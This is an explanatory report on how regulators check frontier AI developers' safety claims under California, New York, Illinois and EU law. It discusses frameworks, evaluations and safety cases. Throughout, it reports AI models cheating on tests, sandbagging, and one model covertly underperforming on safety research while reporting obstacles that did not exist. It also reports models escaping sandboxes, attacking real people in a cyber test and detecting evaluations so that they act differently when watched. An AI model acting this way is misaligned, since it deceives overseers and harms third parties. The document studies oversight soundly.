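# How governments check AI developers' safety claims and conduct, and how trust between the two forms

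## Who makes safety claims, who checks them, and under which laws

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and produce most of the evidence about whether those models are safe. They design the tests, run them, and choose which results to publish and when to release a model. The European Union passed a law on such models in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the companies to disclose part of this evidence. Officials who receive it must decide how much to trust it.

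A developer (also called a "lab") knows much that a government cannot learn from outside, including what data went into the model, how many unpublished tests it ran, how the model behaved when engineers first connected it to the company's own servers, and what its unreleased models can do. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which arises wherever a seller knows the goods better than the buyer does. The developer also benefits from a favourable account, since a reassuring report helps sell the model and makes regulators less likely to intervene. In AI, governments are often short of staff as well as information.

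In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this problem an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. California responded by letting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and by giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. This requires verifiers who understand the material, and there are few of them. One person who worked on the report has since joined the California agency that receives the companies' filings, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

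The gap has limits. Once a model is on sale, anyone can probe it. The developer's own knowledge is also incomplete, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers, so a false safety claim may be an honest mistake. Companies can also have an interest in emphasising danger, since describing a model's hazards advertises its power. Some companies also support regulation. The law firm Hunton notes that industry players as well as safety advocates supported the Illinois bill.

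### From training run to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws need a more precise definition, so US states base theirs on the computing power used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Running continuously, 30,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 39 days to reach that total.

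Computing power is only a proxy for a model's ability, so a company that finds a more efficient way to train can build an equally capable model and stay under the threshold. California's legislators anticipated some of this, and SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who falls under them. For now, developers calculate their own computing use, so whether any duty applies depends first on their own account. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide to the New York statute, advises companies to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions and why they think the law does or does not apply.

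Training has two broad stages. The developer first has the model predict text, and often images or sound, from an enormous collection, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions improve. It then trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards it for good answers. An outsider with the right records could confirm how many chips ran and for how long, but could tell little from those records about what the model had learned.

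An evaluation is a test, run under set conditions, of what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation might measure whether a model can guide a novice through a step in making a biological weapon. Another might measure whether it breaks into a computer without permission when that is the quickest way to finish a task. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the test, and one with access to the records can read what the model did. Someone who has only the published score cannot tell how hard the testers tried or how many other scores went unpublished.

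Companies use their own models internally, including models they have not yet released and sometimes never will. Staff may have a new model write code or run experiments for months. Outsiders see least at this stage, partly because of how SB 53 is worded. The statute ties its public reporting to when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party, and it does not count access given mainly for development or evaluation.

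Suppose a lab finishes training a model in March, uses it for its own research over the summer and starts selling it in September. California requires the lab to publish a report on the model in September, but would never require one if the lab kept the model in-house. Until September, the state receives summaries of the lab's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the lab sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

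When a company releases a model, customers can use it through an app or a programming interface, or download its weights. Outside researchers can then test it at will, but with an app or interface they usually have to test it with the company's filters in place, and the company keeps the logs of how everyone else uses it.

Developers make most of their formal claims in two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, in which a developer publishes which severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and how it acts. The framework is mostly a promise about conduct, and California's SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework". The second is a transparency report, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, limits and test results. Companies often call this a system card, and California accepts a system card that contains the required information.

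"Safety" in these state laws has a narrow meaning. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
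- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a chatbot that drives one vulnerable user to self-harm, however severe the harm. It also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A lab can therefore comply fully with the statute while disclosing little about the harms most users are likely to encounter.

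### The companies and the bodies that check them

The best-known frontier developers are the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The three states place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions and trained an enormous model but not yet sold anything would be a frontier developer but not a large one. California would require it to provide a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but not to have a safety framework.

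Two national bodies specialise in testing AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both employ technical staff who examine models, often before release, and depend on labs agreeing to give them access.

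The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, it has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines.

In the United States, AI developers owe their legal duties to the states. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the confidential summaries on internal use, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53. In Illinois, developers similarly file with the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General enforces the law.

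New York instead chose its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, where a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run the state's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that DIGIT will review companies' frameworks with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital and will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

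These offices are new. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a September 2026 report by the local radio station WRFA, reports the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee, a little over three months before the law was to take effect. Department of Financial Services staff who know cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on it, and the governor's office promised more hires. Even so, at most a few dozen officials will likely read documents written by companies with thousands of technical employees.

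The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in general, which can include false statements about a product's safety. It has no AI statute to enforce.

Private evaluators fill part of the gap in expertise. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete on its own, and studies whether models could escape human control. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deception, such as a model hiding its aims from the people testing it. These groups usually work inside labs by agreement, so the company being examined has a say in what they can see and publish.

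### The laws and their thresholds

The table covers the main statutes as they stood in early December 2026. SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate the auditors of AI companies and place no duty on the developers.

| Law | Place | Signed | In force | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
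| RAISE Act | New York | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| SB 813 | California | 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2027; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Auditors that seek designation as independent verification organizations |
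| AB 1405 | California | By 9 September 2026 | Duty to register from 1 January 2029 | Anyone who offers or conducts audits of AI systems for compliance with state law |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Union | 13 June 2024 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | All providers of such models on the EU market; further duties for the most advanced, presumed above 10^25 operations |

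The three state laws are similar partly because New York changed its law late in the process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) on condition that lawmakers amend it, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's statute. Illinois then borrowed from both. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the threshold definitions in the three laws materially identical, so a developer that one state covers will almost certainly fall under the others' laws if its models operate there, wherever it is headquartered.

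Because the big labs sell nationwide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard. That seems right for the paperwork but less convincing for oversight, because each state still has to read the filings and bring its own cases, and because federal action can override the standard. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could exempt a lab's work for the US government from part of the statute.

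SB 813 creates a legal status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for private assessors that the state finds competent and independent. It expressly allows developers not to hire one. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits of large developers, and that requirement begins in 2028.

European law is broader than the American laws. It presumes that a model is among the most advanced at a tenth of the computing power the American laws use as their threshold, and even providers below that level must keep certain documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include.

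No US federal statute imposed comparable duties on frontier developers in early December 2026. At a Washington panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. The head of a technology trade group expected some movement but questioned how far it would go (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily.

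An outsider who wants more than a lab's word can turn to six kinds of evidence:

- published frameworks and transparency reports, which readers can compare with one another and with what the lab later does;
- incident reports, which a lab must file with the authorities when certain things go wrong;
- government tests, in which public employees try out the model themselves;
- independent audits, in which a private examiner compares a lab's practices with a stated standard;
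- disclosures by employees, who may know what the company left out;
- investigations and legal demands, with which an authority can obtain documents and testimony that a lab would rather keep.

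## What a safety claim says and what would show it to be true

A regulator cannot check a statement as vague as "our model is safe". Developers' system cards and frameworks contain narrower claims, most of which are of five kinds. Each kind needs different evidence, and some of that evidence is much easier for outsiders to get.

### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
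|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do a dangerous thing | Skilled testers try hard, with the filters off, and fail | One credible demonstration | Anyone with unfiltered access, though only the developer knows how hard its own testers tried |
| The safeguards stop misuse | Attackers with time and skill fail to get round the filters | A repeatable way round them | Outsiders can attack a released model, but the developer keeps the logs of actual misuse |
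| The model behaves as intended | Good conduct across varied tests and in real use | Serious misconduct in either | Mostly the developer; customers see only their own sessions |
| We followed our own procedure | Dated records of tests, decisions and approvals | A skipped test, or a release before approval | The developer and its staff |
| Nothing reportable happened | A thorough search of complete logs | One incident | The developer, and sometimes the victim |

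Claims that a model cannot do something are easier to refute than to confirm, because a better tester might succeed where the last one failed. Anthropic made several such claims in its November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it offers to vetted customers and, with stricter filters, to the public as Claude Fable 5.2. One is that the model falls short of the company's second biology threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an exercise from the card in which experts worked on hard research problems with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger accepts Anthropic's verdict but complains that it is unclear what higher number would have reversed it. The complaint is fair, because an outsider cannot tell whether a model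 passed a test if nobody set the failing mark beforehand.

Scores can also misstate a model's ability in either direction. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while "sandbagging", where a model underperforms in a test, makes it look less capable. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 Astra model, its own biology tests showed little progress since the previous version, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects sandbagging in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, though the two sets of tests may have measured different things.

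Developers often do not publish the number needed to check a claim about safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than the version before it, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. Both statements can be true if the old filters blocked many harmless requests. To check, a regulator would need to know how many harmful requests got through each version. OpenAI was more forthcoming about a weakness, reporting in its GPT-6.2 card that the models had become easier to "jailbreak" (talk out of their refusals) and that it had adjusted the refusals in response.

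The scope of a test matters as much as its result. Anthropic (2026) published an alignment risk report on 7 April and corrected it three days later to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole. Readers of the first version had little chance of knowing this.

The third kind of claim, that a model behaves as intended, covers far more situations than anyone can test. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its earlier model Mythos 5 showed "more aligned behavior than models from other developers" in tests, but noted that it sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK institute tested the same model's hacking skills the next month, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.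 The June claim compared scores, so the incident did not strictly contradict it, but a reader who took it as a forecast of conduct would have been misled. By September Anthropic was writing of "increased uncertainty" after such incidents.

Claims about procedure should be the easiest to settle for anyone with access to the records. OpenAI states in its GPT-6.2 card that Astra reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework, and that the company applied its strongest safeguards yet. An inspector could ask who made that decision, when they made it, and when engineers switched the safeguards on, but the public sees only the conclusion. Even an accurate account of procedure can leave out what matters most. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested one of OpenAI's Astra models before release, disclosed that it got four business days for the work, according to NPR's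 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Independent evaluations often need at least 20, according to the evaluators' own standard.

The reliability of a claim that nothing reportable happened depends on how thoroughly the developer looked. A transparency report comes out at release, so it can make this claim only about testing and internal use, and the developer has to say how much of that activity it recorded and examined. After its own incident, the UK institute said it had found no resulting real-world harm and had so far scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Asking models what they did is a poor substitute for reading the logs. In the institute's study of cheating, models that had cheated both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. OpenAI's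 card reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Evaluation, verification and the safety case

An evaluation produces a result, such as Mythos 5.2 solving 341 of the 869 problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In verification, someone other than the party that made a specific claim checks it against evidence that could show it to be false. A verifier might repeat the ExploitGym test, or confirm from Anthropic's records that the model in the test was the model on sale. The second check matters because the tested model can differ from the released one. The evaluator METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

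Even a confirmed score does not establish that a model is safe enough to release. To show that, a developer needs what engineers call a safety case, which AINews defines as a documented, evidence-based argument that a system can operate within acceptable risk bounds. Anthropic's April report has roughly this form. It sets out a threat model and specific pathways to harm, describes its method for assessing the risk, and then presents the evidence.

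Writing such an argument for every model takes time, and Anthropic releases models often, so it describes what has changed since the last one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reviewed eight numbered claims from its earlier argument. The new model was better at acting covertly, which weakened the first claim, though in the company's view not by enough to invalidate the argument. Its greater capabilities also weakened the third and fourth claims, but the company judged that its conclusions had more support than they needed. It treated the other five claims as intact. The blogger thezvi likes the format but worries that, over time, a company can dismiss each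 small change until the original argument no longer holds. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may be insufficient for the next.

So a regulator can verify every number in a safety case and still reject the reasoning.

### Following a framework and having a good one

When a company is accused of carelessness, people often confuse whether it followed its own framework with whether the framework is good enough. Records can mostly show whether the company complied, but judging whether the framework is adequate requires a view on which dangers are real, which precautions work and how much risk the public should bear.

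One of Anthropic's thresholds illustrates both. It marks the point at which AI doubles the pace of the company's own AI research, and it applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. The Mythos 5.2 card stated that internal use of the model did not double the pace of progress. A few days earlier, METR had published an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times for a newer internal model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When METR refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were two or more. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing the day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

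Whether Anthropic complied with its own threshold on release day is a close question, because the estimate concerned a different model and its margin of error spanned the threshold. An auditor who only compared the company's conduct with its framework would not examine whether the framework is adequate. The danger might begin at a speedup of 1.5 rather than 2, or the precautions that follow might be too weak at any speed.

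A lab that keeps its safety promises can know less about its model than a lab that breaks them. If one lab promises a single day of testing by its own staff and completes it, while another promises eight weeks of testing by three outside groups and releases its model after seven, the second lab will know far more about its model despite having broken its framework. If the law punishes only the breach, it gives labs a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 runs this risk because it lets the Attorney General seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework but leaves the developer to choose the thresholds. Setting minimum thresholds in law would address this, but legislators would have to predict which tests will still be informative in two years.

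### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a developer tests 3,000 times whether a model will delete files that it has no permission to touch, and it never does. If the model's true failure rate is p, and each run is independent of the others, the probability of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^3000. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n. (The exact numerator is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996.)

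The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But if customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, the clean test result does not rule out 10,000 failures a day, a rate of 0.1%. To lower the upper bound to ten failures a day, the developer would need 3 million clean runs.

All this assumes that the 3,000 runs are a random sample of the tasks customers will set. Suppose that in 2% of real tasks the model works for hours with access to a company's passwords, that it fails in one in ten of those, and that it never fails elsewhere. A test set without such tasks will show no failures, however large it is. The real failure rate is 0.2%, or 20,000 failures a day, which is twice the supposed maximum. Running 3 million more tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in a wrong number. Developers are familiar with this pattern. AINews reports that many of the behaviours OpenAI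 looks for in its coding agents tend to appear only in long, realistic sessions where the model has many tools.

The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch half, the upper bound doubles.

Tests can also provoke more bad behavior than real use would. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These rates are useful for comparing the two models, but multiplying 3.1% by the number of tasks customers set each day would not give a realistic count of daily escapes, because customers rarely set tasks that the model can complete only by breaking out.

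### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is a harder problem for the same calculation than missing tasks are. A developer can add missing tasks to a test set, but adding more tests does not help if the model recognises them as tests and behaves differently as a result.

Measured rates of evaluation awareness have risen quickly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put them at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release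 version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend line.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced of it. *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, published by The Decoder, describes a 2025 study in which all nine models guessed "test" too often. If a model suspected a test everywhere, it might behave the same everywhere, and its test results would then carry over to real use. The problem arises when models suspect tests more often during testing than in real use. OpenAI measured this difference in six models in a study published in November 2026. The models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real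 ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

These counts cover only what models wrote, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK institute found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

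Anthropic's launch statement for the 5.2 models, carried in Macedonian in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, acknowledges that their outputs more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than those of any of its other recent models. The company says this makes the models' real-world performance harder to judge, and it expects the difficulty to grow. Its 2026 Risk Report allows that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. For that reason, Anthropic intends to keep up parallel lines of argument. Its "low" risk rating for Mythos 5.2 therefore rests partly on other evidence, most of it held inside the company, such as monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and studies of the model's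 inner workings.

Suppose that in 96% of the 3,000 clean runs, the model considered whether it was in a test. If those runs are no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, only 120 informative runs remain. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 3/120, or 2.5%, so 10 million tasks a day could include up to 250,000 failures. This is the most pessimistic case, since a model may well behave the same whether or not it suspects a test.

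A model may even behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI's study compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in real coding sessions, and all six did better in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' interpretation of the test seems to explain part of the gap. When they correctly identified it as a test of respect for warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they misidentified it as a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. The tests matched the real sessions only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was a fair guide to how the models ranked, though it predicted poorly how often any of them would fail.

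Regulators should therefore treat good and bad results differently. When a model suspects a test, its good conduct is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere, but its bad conduct still counts, even if it reasoned that nothing around it was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reports an investigation of the UK incident for the institute, gives this advice. The investigation found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

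Improvement from one model to the next is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they examined after the incident, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The two explanations are better training and awareness of the test. A regulator who sees a falling rate of misconduct in successive system cards should also ask for each model's rate of evaluation awareness.

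### The Volkswagen comparison

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the gap by measuring cars' emissions while driving them on the road. Similarly, if an AI system can detect a safety test, the test measures only how the system behaves when tested, so a regulator who wants to know how it behaves in ordinary use has to measure it there.

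The comparison is misleading about intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. A model can develop evaluation awareness in training without anyone programming it, and AI developers have themselves published much of the evidence for it. A clean result may mislead the company as much as the regulator. Fraud law fits that situation poorly, although a company that advertised scores from tests it knew were unreliable would be much closer to Volkswagen's position.

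The Volkswagen comparison is also misleading about the direction of the error. Volkswagen's software made the cars cleaner in the test, whereas OpenAI's models did worse in theirs, so a regulator cannot correct for the error by lowering every score. The remedy is harder to apply to AI models, too. Investigators could find the switch in the car's software and continuously measure a known gas at the tailpipe. A model's weights contain no such line of code, its serious failures are rare, and people may disagree about whether an action was a failure. A researcher can buy a car and test it on the road, but the closest equivalent for an AI model is a check of logs that belong to the developer.

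### What evaluators say tests cannot show

The people who run these tests acknowledge their limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from the results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that each step from a single model to a system of several agents adds sources of variation. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce said that there is no single answer to whether the tests at any given time are sufficient.

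Who runs a test can also affect its results. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce gave models identical tasks while changing who they appeared to be working for. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Tests run by a lab's own staff may therefore make a model look slightly better than it is. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, concludes that auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of past use do not let anyone anticipate new problems.

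All of these people want to keep testing. Stosz called evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence about safety, and Mallen thinks they have already supported the reassuring finding that current models do not appear to game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal. Tests are also good at finding problems. A test revealed what Mythos 5 would do to strangers on the internet, and OpenAI has used AI agents to search for faults in its models by varying the tasks and trying again. Those searches found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

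Tests and records of real use can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers noticed in their ordinary work that when a task concerned safety research, GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. The company's automatic monitors had not flagged this as misalignment. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that the researchers then built a test with matched tasks, and the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was framed as safety research, against about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. Daily use had revealed a fault that nobody was testing for, and the test measured it under controlled conditions.

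Logs also have limits as evidence, and OpenAI lists several. Monitors miss some misconduct, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. When a safeguard blocks an action, the logs don't show what the model would have done next. A model may also behave differently for OpenAI's researchers than for a hospital or a bank.

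## Promises and public safety reports

Much of what outsiders know about an AI company's precautions comes from documents the company wrote itself. How far a regulator can rely on such a document depends partly on what happens to a company that ignores it. A voluntary commitment is a company's public statement that it will do something no law requires. A duty to publish is a legal requirement to release certain information, but it does not regulate the company's conduct. A duty to do what it has published also legally requires the company to act as its documents say it will.

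Suppose a lab announces that it will test every new model for hacking ability before release, then skips the test for one model because a rival is about to launch. If the promise was voluntary, the lab risks bad press and perhaps a complaint to the FTC that it deceived its customers. If the law only required the lab to publish its test results, a careful reader might notice that one was missing, but skipping the test would break no rule. If the law required the lab to follow its published plan, skipping the test would be a violation, and the state could seek a penalty without showing that the model was dangerous.

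### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds on that practice. Legislators found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework of its own. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

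- the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them;
- the precautions it takes when a model reaches a threshold;
- how it reviews the tests and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- its use of outsiders to assess risks and precautions;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- risks from internal use, including a model getting round its overseers;
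- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice;
- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens;
- when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report.

The state supplies these headings and the company writes everything under them, so the company's wording determines whether a promise can be checked. If a company writes "We will not release a model until the safety committee has approved it in writing," an investigator can compare that promise with dated records. A cautious lawyer would prefer "We consider safety input as part of major releases," because almost no conduct could break it. According to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, one of the choices California faces in implementing the law is how detailed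 frameworks should be.

SB 53 also bars all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

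According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception matters more in AI than in most industries because labs can be honestly wrong about their own models. It would probably cover a lab that published a clean test result without knowing that the model had recognised the test. If the lab's own staff had warned in writing that the result was unreliable, the lab would struggle to show its statement was reasonable.

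A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, objects that the law's truthfulness duty encourages companies to stay silent. A company that never discusses catastrophic risk in interviews or blog posts cannot mislead anyone there. The public would lose useful information, since labs have volunteered much of what it knows about dangerous behaviour in their models. The law reduces the problem by making the central disclosures compulsory and protecting honest mistakes, but an executive can still decline to answer a journalist's question.

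### What the public can read and what only the state sees

A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. If the developer does not count as large, the report only has to include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page, and the developer does not have to include any test results.

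Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. They do not have to publish the assessments themselves or anything the evaluators wrote. They must also publish a new report when they substantially modify an existing model, but each developer's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial.

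The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use go only to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying assessments public, but an analysis by the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments. Confidentiality may make labs more candid, and details of an unreleased model would be useful to thieves and competitors. However, it also prevents outside researchers from comparing what a lab tells the state with what it tells customers.

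Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. An investigator who suspects that a company hid an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret can therefore ask for the original, while the public must rely on the company's description of what it removed.

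### How companies kept their promises of 2023 and 2024

The first prominent promises came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included having insiders and outsiders test models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on models' abilities and limits.

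At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The framework requirement in California's SB 53 closely resembles this promise, but it does not require a lab to name a point at which it would stop developing or deploying a model.

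In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the earlier set of eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54%.

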